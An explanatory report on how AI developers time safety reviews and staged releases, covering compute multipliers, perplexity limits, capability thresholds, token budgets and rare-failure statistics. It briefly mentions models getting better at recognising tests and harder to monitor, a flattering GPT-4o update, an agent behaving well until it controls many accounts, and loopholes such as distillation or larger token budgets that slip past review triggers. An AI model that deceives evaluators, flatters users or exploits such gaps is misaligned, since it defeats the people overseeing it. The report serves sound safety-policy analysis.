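Anthropic's later policies do not explain why it chose 4x over 3x or 5x, but they do explain the change to the time limit. According to Anthropic's changelog, testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. This is useful first-hand evidence of the drawbacks of small steps, although it concerns the time limit rather than the compute multiplier. The most likely explanation is that 4x was a practical compromise, small enough to fit inside a 6x buffer and large enough to give reviewers time to do their work.

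One objection is that a model at 3x could go without a full examination. Under the May 2025 policy, a model that did not meet the "notably more capable" standard needed no further testing. If Heron's successor has three times its effective compute and is ready five months later, it falls short of both limits, and the developer could release it on the strength of Heron's assessment. But Anthropic estimates that later training adds 3x a year, so five months of it adds another 1.6x, and the successor may be 4.7x ahead of Heron in practice.

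This objection has partial answers. Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment first, so a 3x model would at least go through automated tests, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment at any time. The next small increase in compute would trigger one anyway. If the buffer is large enough, a 3x model is safe by design, because the previous review already allowed for growth up to 4x. A smaller multiplier doesn't remove the objection, since a 2x rule would let through a model at 1.9x. The last review has to leave enough room for the next model, and without a buffer a developer can't show that it did.

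It may be better to run cheap tests more often than expensive ones. For example, a developer could run automated tests at every 1.5x increase in training compute and bring in specialists at every 4x, or sooner if the automated scores rise faster than expected. Over a hundredfold increase, that would take 12 rounds of automated tests and four full reviews. The specialists would do no more scheduled work than under a plain 4x rule, and the automated tests would probably detect a sudden jump at 3x.

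### Why the multiplier became harder to apply

The multiplier worked best when most progress came from larger pretraining runs, and reinforcement learning made it less reliable. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining and use the time limit to cover any later gains. By April 2025, OpenAI was releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training. If gains after pretraining ran at 10x a year instead of 3x, six months of them would amount to 3.2x. A model just under both of Anthropic's limits could then have advanced almost 13x between full assessments.

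Adding the compute used for reinforcement learning to the total doesn't solve the problem, because the same number of operations can produce a large improvement in one phase of training and almost none in the other. Developers would need a conversion factor between the phases, and it would change as methods improved.

Distillation causes a different problem. It trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which may give the small model much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the compute. If the developer distills Heron into a small model using 5% of Heron's training compute, a rule that counts only raw compute would require no review, even though the new model might write attack code almost as well as Heron. A measure based on performance would catch this only if the tests cover the skills that the small model has copied. OpenAI now reviews distilled models that show "unexpectedly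 significant increases in capability". It ordinarily asks for no additional safeguards if the original model was below its High threshold, the level at which it requires strong safeguards before release.

The rules were meant to cover better algorithms by counting effective compute, but the measured gain from an algorithm depends on the test. A new method might be worth 6x on computer code and 2x on general science. A developer that weights the two equally would average them to about 3.5x (the square root of 6 × 2), below the 4x limit. But for a hacking threshold, the relevant increase is 6x. A developer could instead use the largest increase in any risky subject, which would mean more frequent reviews.

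Algorithmic gains can also outpace reviews. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated an AI's ability to find and confirm a 2x gain in compute efficiency by itself as a sign of Critical risk, the highest level. Each such gain would use up the full increase allowed between reviews under OpenAI's 2x rule, without any new hardware. The 2025 version defines the Critical level partly as achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks in OpenAI's example) and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's comprehensive assessments were meant to take about a month after a model reached the limit, so at a four-week pace reviewers would finish with one generation at about the time the next was ready.

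### What triggers a review now

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no compute multiplier. OpenAI reviews a release or update if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no earlier report on safeguards deals with the risks. Its examples include:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights;
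- an update or distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

OpenAI can also select a checkpoint for review during training if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. These rules cover increases in a model's permissions that a compute multiplier would miss, but they rely on prediction. A developer can't know that an update is unexpectedly capable until it tests it, so the last of these triggers works only if the developer runs a test that takes little compute on every update. The framework requires automated tests for every covered model, which leaves open what happens to a model that OpenAI wrongly assumed was not covered.

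OpenAI has tightened its practice since then. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from internal to external deployment. For models that only staff will use, this is stricter than the 2025 rules, but it still doesn't limit how far a model may advance within the research stage before a review.

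Anthropic removed the 4x rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. The policy also calls for an additional analysis between reports when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an additional analysis.

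Unlike the old assessment, a Risk Report can look back at a decision Anthropic made between reports to use a model internally, after the step has already happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a separate review that takes place before internal deployment. Among the limitations of its case for safety, the report lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is the hazard the 4x rule was meant to contain.

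Google DeepMind replaced its fixed 6x rule in February 2025 with alert thresholds, which are test scores set low enough that a model should not reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the threshold. Of the three replacements, this one is closest to the inequality above, because it ties how often the company tests to the buffer. But it gives outsiders no number to check. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, made evaluation frequency a criterion in its 2025 assessment. An outside rater can judge "4x or six months" much more easily than a promise to test when a model seems significantly better.

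The change also matters if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a schedule based on a compute multiplier triggers more frequent reviews as progress accelerates, while a calendar schedule doesn't. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, effective compute grows 81x in a year instead of 9x. The table compares each kind of schedule at those rates.

| | 9x a year | 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
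| Time between reviews under a 4x rule | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Growth between reports three months apart | 1.7x | 3x |
| Growth between reports six months apart | 3x | 9x |

A six-month schedule is stricter than the old 4x rule at the slower rate, but allows more than twice the growth at the faster one. Anthropic's additional analyses could fill the gap, but only if the company notices that a model is significantly more capable. The acceleration itself has also been hard to measure. Anthropic revised its definition of dramatically faster progress in both April and July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

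Some numerical limits may return in another form. Pachocki's proposal for common limits would measure the model's performance directly, without converting it into compute. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal comes from one company and that no other developer has agreed to it yet.

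## Steps measured by capability instead of compute

A developer can also schedule reviews at measured levels of ability, regardless of the compute used to reach them. OpenAI already does this in part through *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which applies High and Critical levels to abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new ones and needs safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has classed its model GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement.

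Applying such levels to several companies at once is an older idea. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when tests reveal dangerous abilities in one developer's model, that developer and its competitors should pause related work. They would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

Before training begins, a developer can schedule compute-based reviews, but it can learn that a model has crossed a capability threshold only by testing it. A capability rule therefore still has to include a testing frequency.

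### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for industry standards. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to define these thresholds by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations.

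To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that its model is monitorable, meaning people can tell what it is doing and why. OpenAI chose this criterion because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It did not specify the first threshold's value, the distance between thresholds, or a test of monitorability.

The rationale for the proposal comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki suggests that developing a successor to this method could be the milestone that allows the industry past its first limit. He expects current alignment checks to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.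 A developer would then have its least reliable safety evidence just as it reached the threshold, so it makes sense to ask for better monitoring first.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, testers take text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

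log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 100% has a perplexity of 1, the minimum. A model that always narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* explains, has a perplexity of 10.

For example, suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.15. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

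OpenAI published log-perplexities for its own models, measured on its internal code. Microsoft later tested one of its models on the same data. The middle column below assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
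| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | – |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

The last row is a forecast. As Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out, Pachocki is not proposing that range as the limit, but it gives a sense of scale. The model at 0.76 is 0.06 from the top of the range, which is less than the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the industry wanted three reviews over that distance, including one at the top, each step could be at most 0.02.

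Perplexity has several advantages as a trigger for reviews. A developer can calculate it with little compute throughout pretraining and stop the run at a chosen value. It also automatically reflects better algorithms, whether people or AI systems discovered them. This would matter more if, as Pachocki thinks possible, AI produces many pretraining advances in quick succession as early as 2027. Perplexity is probably also harder for a model to fake than an ordinary test result, because testers read the probabilities directly and don't rely on the model's effort.

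A step in perplexity is closely related to a step in effective compute. If each doubling of compute lowers log-perplexity by 0.02, a review after every 0.02 drop is a review after every doubling. The main new element in OpenAI's proposal is therefore the fixed common limit, since a multiplier lets a developer continue indefinitely if it stops for each review.

### Why perplexity is not enough

Laboratories can't yet compare their scores because they use different test data and different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they give its tokens add up to 2.4 for each model. Log-perplexity is the average per token, so if one tokenizer divides the passage into two tokens and the other into three, the first model scores 1.2 and the second scores 0.8. The lower score makes the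 second model look much better, but the gap comes entirely from the tokenizers.

Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, suggested that laboratories report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, and both models in the example would score about 0.29. The industry would still need shared test data and would have to keep it secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a better score without a better model.

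Even within one company, equal drops in log-perplexity may not bring equal gains in capability. People could continue most sentences in several ways, so no model can predict text perfectly, and log-perplexity has a floor above zero. Nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models get close to the floor. If he is right, a rule with a fixed step of 0.02 would allow larger leaps every year, as models became more dangerous.

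Because perplexity misses gains made after pretraining, a developer could also stop pretraining just short of an agreed limit and keep improving the model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's plan is to use other evaluations too, but it has not said which ones, or what happens when their results conflict with perplexity.

The link between perplexity and danger is weak in another way. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the sudden results in mathematics but doubts that it shows lower perplexity caused them, since many things about the models were improving at once. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Without such predictions, the industry can't show that models just short of any limit it chooses are safe.

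### Amodei's capability checkpoints

Amodei also wants developers to stop at measured levels of capability, but he would have the government set them. In his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called for regulation "focused on keeping capabilities in balance with safety". La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* describes the plan as letting the technology advance while requiring tests, audits and safety measures before models cross certain levels.

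Amodei's essay of 30 November made this the last of five principles for legislation. According to Diario TI, the law would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. A qualified government agency would choose the thresholds. Amodei did not suggest values for them, though he welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

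He prefers this to a cap on computing power. One reason is that limits on inputs may be "gameable", as his September essay conceded, according to The New Indian Express. A developer could stay under a compute cap by using better algorithms or distillation, but a limit on capability would still apply. It also wouldn't restrict a developer that used a lot of compute to build a model with no dangerous skills.

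But a compute cap is easier to check. An inspector can count chips and estimate how long they ran, whereas measured capability depends on which tests are used and how hard the testers try. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI development, thinks nobody can measure the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI believes keeping control of AI would require a cap on the rate of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

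OpenAI's version relies on companies agreeing among themselves and gives the government no specific role, which makes it faster to start but legally riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that under American antitrust law such deals can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. A threshold set by an agency would reduce that problem, but the agency would need people who understand the tests as well as the developers do. The two proposals are compatible, since companies could publish comparable scores now and a regulator could turn some of them into limits later.

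### Smooth averages and sudden skills

The right spacing between thresholds depends on how evenly abilities grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) started the best-known dispute about this by collecting tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this suddenly, tests on a smaller model may give no warning.

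Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose each sum on a test has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will answer about 8% of the sums correctly. At 80% per digit it will answer 33%, and at 95% it will answer 77%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the score shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the sudden jumps largely disappeared.

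This finding is only partly reassuring, because some real harms are also all-or-nothing. A cyberattack with 32 steps may fail if any step fails. If each step works 90% of the time and the attacker can't retry, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. That rises to 19% if each step is 95% reliable, and to 72% at 99%. A victim would see a sudden change even though the skill grew smoothly. Evaluations should therefore measure the reliability of each step, which will show progress while the complete attack is still failing.

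*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well once they reached the same log-perplexity. On some tasks, the models performed at chance until their log-perplexity fell below a particular value, even with more gradual scoring. This supports using perplexity as a common scale, but also suggests that a small drop in perplexity can bring a new skill.

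*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a task made the ability to do it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, the researchers could use this to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to 4x more compute. A developer could do the same before a training run, though a method that predicts scores on school-style tests may fail to predict hacking ability.

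Broad measures of capability have risen fairly steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch put recent growth at about 14 points a year, so a developer keeping pace with the frontier would gain about 7 points between reviews held six months apart.

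An index like this is useful for noticing a general speedup in progress, but it can hide a jump in one skill. If the index were a simple average of 20 skill scores, a 60-point rise in hacking would raise it by only 3 points. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but any single measure of general ability has this weakness.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large a single jump can be. This test, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. The foundation reported a best score of 0.50% at the March 2026 launch. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, about four months later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, six weeks after that. A developer extrapolating from the first period would have expected a gain of about 10 points in the second, but the actual gain was about 33. The models come from different companies,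 and solving puzzles is not dangerous, but if scores on a hacking test rose as fast as in those six weeks, they would use up a 20-point safety buffer in less than a month.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that manages what a model sees and remembers during a task) that used features designed by OpenAI. The extra 37 points came from elicitation alone, with no change to the model's weights.

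### Converting time into capability

METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It defines length by how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and Anthropic later estimated doubling times of about four months. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8x, in a six-month gap between reviews.

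| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Longest gap that keeps growth to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3x | 1.8x | 7 months |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 4 months |
| 89 days | 2.0x | 4.1x | 2.9 months |

A developer that wants to keep each step to a doubling should therefore review its models at least every four months, and more often if progress speeds up.

This calculation works only up to a point, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which include too few long ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth of 2.8x would take that horizon to about 34 hours, but a reviewer could report only that it was above 16. The largest step from 12 hours that METR could measure reliably is about 1.3x. Before allowing a larger step, a developer would need longer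 tasks, which take time to build and calibrate because skilled people have to do them first.

Doubling the time horizon also doesn't necessarily double the danger. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does. A small rise in a test score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If an attack on a company takes an expert 14 hours, an increase in time horizon from two hours to four may matter little, while an increase from 10 to 20 may make the attack possible.

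Reviewers can deal with this partly by giving each dangerous skill its own margin and scheduling the next review according to which margin could run out first. Suppose that, with good elicitation, Heron scores 49% on the hacking test, 11 points below the level believed dangerous, and that the fastest recent gain on this test was 5 points a month. On a biology test, it has 30 points left and the fastest gain was 3 points a month. At those rates, the hacking margin could be gone in 2.2 months and the biology margin in 10. The developer should test hacking again within two months, even if a general index shows nothing unusual. It should also leave some room for a gain faster than any so far, since the jump on ARC-AGI-3 suggests one is possible.

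### The same model with a larger token budget

A model can become more capable without further training by using more computing power on each task. This computing power is called inference compute, and developers often measure it in tokens. An agent with a larger token budget can reason for longer, try more approaches and recover from more mistakes.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI had models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 14 hours. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no special skill for this, and AISI found no sign of a plateau.

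Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, a gain of about 0.45 steps a month. A 59% improvement from using ten times the tokens would add 5.8 steps to the 9.8, which could be roughly equal to 13 months of progress in models.

A review therefore holds only for the token budget it tested. Suppose Heron's developer tests it with 10 million tokens per task, finds that it completes 10 of the 32 steps, and approves it. Two months later, a sales team lets large customers use 100 million tokens per task, and with that budget Heron may complete 16 steps. Its weights, training compute and perplexity haven't changed, so none of the rules based on those measures would require another review.

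The developer can treat the token budget as one of the model's permissions and cap it at the level tested. Raising the cap would then count as a step. The cap works only for a hosted model, and even then imperfectly, because a determined user can save the results of one session and continue in another. A user who has downloaded the weights is limited only by cost, which tends to fall. If the price of running Heron dropped by 90%, someone who could afford 10 million tokens at the time of the review could afford 100 million.

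Testing with a larger token budget than customers will get is safer. AISI found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, so a developer can test at several budgets and extend the line. If Heron completes 4 steps with 1 million tokens, 10 with 10 million and 16 with 100 million, extending the line gives 22 with a billion. The developer can then compare 22, instead of the 10 completed with 10 million tokens, with the level it considers dangerous. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at 100 million tokens would cost $10,000, which a frontier developer can afford. Ten attempts at a billion tokens would cost $100,000, so the developer would probably run those only for the few skills closest to a threshold.

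## How many users a release needs before a problem shows

A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test with a few thousand prompts. It is more likely to appear after release, so each stage has to last until users have had enough conversations to expose it.

Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance p of failing, independently of the others. One use avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, and n uses all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

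1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ has to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, which gives

n ≈ 3/p.

A failure that occurs on average once in 100,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300,000 uses, but only a 63% chance in 100,000. If no failures appear in n uses, a developer can apply what statisticians call the rule of three and rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

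### Failures that nobody reports

A developer also has to find out that a failure happened. If q is the chance that it notices any given case, each use produces a noticed failure with probability pq, and the requirement rises to

n ≈ 3/(pq).

For example, if half of users recognise a bad answer and 40% of those report it, q is 0.2. Some faults have a much lower q. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users excessively, a fault that users may enjoy and never report.

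Suppose Heron's developer first opens its chat service to 1,000 people who each have 20 conversations a day, for a daily total of 20,000. To catch a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the developer needs 300,000 of them, which takes 15 days if it notices every case. If it notices one case in five, it needs 1.5 million conversations, which takes 75 days. The table also shows a service with five million conversations a day.

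| Failure rate | 20,000 a day, all cases noticed | 20,000 a day, one in five noticed | 5 million a day, one in five noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 hours | 18 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 days | 75 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 4 years | 21 years | 30 days |

Better monitoring can shorten a stage without exposing more people. If an automated monitor raised q from 20% to 80%, the stage would need 19 days instead of 75.

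A developer notices a problem sooner with a larger release, but the same number of failures happen first, on average. If the developer notices one failure in five, an average of five happen up to and including the first one it notices, whether the release has 1,000 users or a million. A smaller release helps afterwards, because fewer failures happen while the developer responds.

### What driving shows about rare harms

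Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Google's self-driving test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only death rates more than about 200 times the human one. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate.

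Those calculations assume that no failures occur. If some do, the developer needs much more data to estimate their rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires the developer to observe about 96 failures, or (1.96/0.2)². For deaths at the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years of driving. For Heron's one-in-100,000 failure, it means 9.6 million conversations, or 480 days with the first 1,000 users. A developer can therefore discover a problem long before it can tell whether a new version has made the problem slightly better or worse.

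A popular chatbot accumulates conversations much faster than 100 cars accumulate miles. At five million conversations a day, it would reach 275 million in 55 days, but it would already be in general release by then. If a failure could kill people, a small trial can't show that it is rare enough, so the developer needs evidence from other kinds of testing.

### Letting results set the next stage

Many websites release changes to a small share of users and compare those users with everyone else. Companies often choose the shares by habit. At LinkedIn, staff used more than 300 different sequences of release percentages in 2015, and spent about as long at 5% as at 50%. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) proposed a system for LinkedIn that recommends the next percentage from the results so far.

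The system separates a release into four phases. Early stages limit risk, and a week or more at 50% measures the effect as precisely as possible. Two optional phases then check that the servers can handle the load and whether the effect lasts. In the early phase, the possible stages are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, and the risk of moving to a stage is

risk = size of the change × share of users it affects × share of users in the release.

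For example, suppose a new version reduces completed tasks by 4% among people who use a coding tool, and they make up half of all users. At the 10% stage, the risk is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2%. At 25% it is 0.5%. If the company tolerates 0.3%, the next stage should be 10%. The formula sets a minimum for both the share of users affected and the share who get the release, so a very harmful change counts as too risky even if it affects few people.

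Each day, the system tests whether the risk of each larger stage is tolerable and recommends the largest stage that passes. In a replay of 484 past experiments, it cleared 58% of them to expand after one day at 5% of users, and a full week of data supported all of these decisions. It stopped 29% of the experiments before they reached 50% of users. The others reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had originally taken.

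LinkedIn's settings favour speed. They allow up to a 20% chance of wrongly approving a risky expansion, but only a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the system recommends expanding anyway. This default is reasonable for a web page change that the company can quickly reverse, but poor for an AI agent that can delete files. Heron's trial has 140,000 conversations a week. If the developer notices one failure in five, it has only a 24% chance of seeing the one-in-100,000 failure in that week, so LinkedIn's default would expand the release about three times out of four.

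A slow release can also do more harm than a fast one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Two weeks at 10% of users would be too small a trial to detect the loss, while two days at 50% would detect it and lose less revenue in total.

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, replaced the separate limit on each stage with one risk budget for the whole release. The developer chooses the largest total loss it will accept, B, and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The loss is the difference between how users of the new version fared and how they would have fared with the old one. The algorithm works as follows:

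1. Before the release, set B and δ.
2. Before each stage t, set a limit bₜ on the total loss by the end of that stage, which can't be more than B. Also set Δₜ, the chance of exceeding the limit in that stage. The product of all the terms (1 − Δₜ) must be at least 1 − δ. With ten equal stages and δ at 5%, each Δₜ is about 0.5%.
3. Use the results so far to estimate the average outcome under each version, the uncertainty in those averages and how much individual users vary. For the first stage, use a similar release or a small pilot.
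4. Check whether half of the available users could receive the new version with at most a Δₜ chance of exceeding bₜ. If so, give it to half, and keep the others on the old version for comparison.
5. If not, find the largest group size m for which the predicted loss plus z standard deviations stays within bₜ, where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to Δₜ. Both the prediction and its standard deviation depend on m, and squaring the equation turns it into a quadratic that gives m directly.
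6. If no group size works, give the new version to nobody in this stage.
7. Run the stage, add its results to the data and return to step 2, until the stages have used up δ.

Suppose a developer has $400 of its budget left and expects the new version to cost $1 per customer in refunds, give or take $0.50. Individual costs have a standard deviation of $4.50, and the developer accepts a 0.5% chance of going over budget, so z is about 2.58. Ignoring uncertainty about earlier losses, the next stage can include 154 customers. If more data narrowed the uncertainty in the average from $0.50 to $0.10 without changing the expected cost per customer, the stage could include 219.

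In simulations with a 5% tolerance, the algorithm exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time across four types of outcome. It failed to control the risk when the new version became worse at every stage, because earlier results made the next stage look safer than it was. The algorithm would also fail, for the same reason, with an agent that behaves well until it controls 1,000 accounts.

The algorithm also has trouble with rare failures. If the first 500 users have no failures, the estimated loss and its variation can both be zero, and unless the developer started with a pessimistic assumption, the formula will approve half the population. The rule of three gives a more cautious limit. After n uses with no noticed failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3/(nq). If the developer can tolerate H failures in the next stage, that stage should have at most

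N = H × n × q / 3

uses. For example, after 300,000 clean conversations with one failure in five noticed, a developer that can tolerate 30 failures could allow 600,000 more conversations. If each failure might wipe a company's files and it can tolerate an expected 0.3 of them, it could allow only 6,000. The clean trial would then hardly justify any further use, and the developer would have to reduce the model's permissions or find other evidence that it is safe.

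### Forecasting failures from a small test

The rule of three uses one average failure rate, but some prompts are much riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in a large release from a small test. The paper calculates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour. These probabilities show how close the model is to misbehaving, even if every answer in the test was harmless.

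The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in prompts divides the exponent by the same factor, here 1.5. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. More exactly, if Q is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the researchers fit the straight line

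−ln(−ln Q) = c + k ln n

to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for extreme values.

To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the prompts.

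The study also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing instructions for a weapon, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%.

Before each release stage, a developer could forecast the worst answer the model would give at that stage's expected number of requests. The developer would need to leave a wide margin for error, because Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts up to about 1,000 times the size of the original test, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. They also assumed that users would keep sending the same kinds of prompts.

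### Replaying real conversations on an unreleased model

A developer that already has a popular model can try its successor on real requests without exposing any users to it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

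When a problem's real rate changed by at least 1.5x, the replay had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On problems that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test. The replay was less useful for problems whose rates barely changed. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The researchers updated the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the results.

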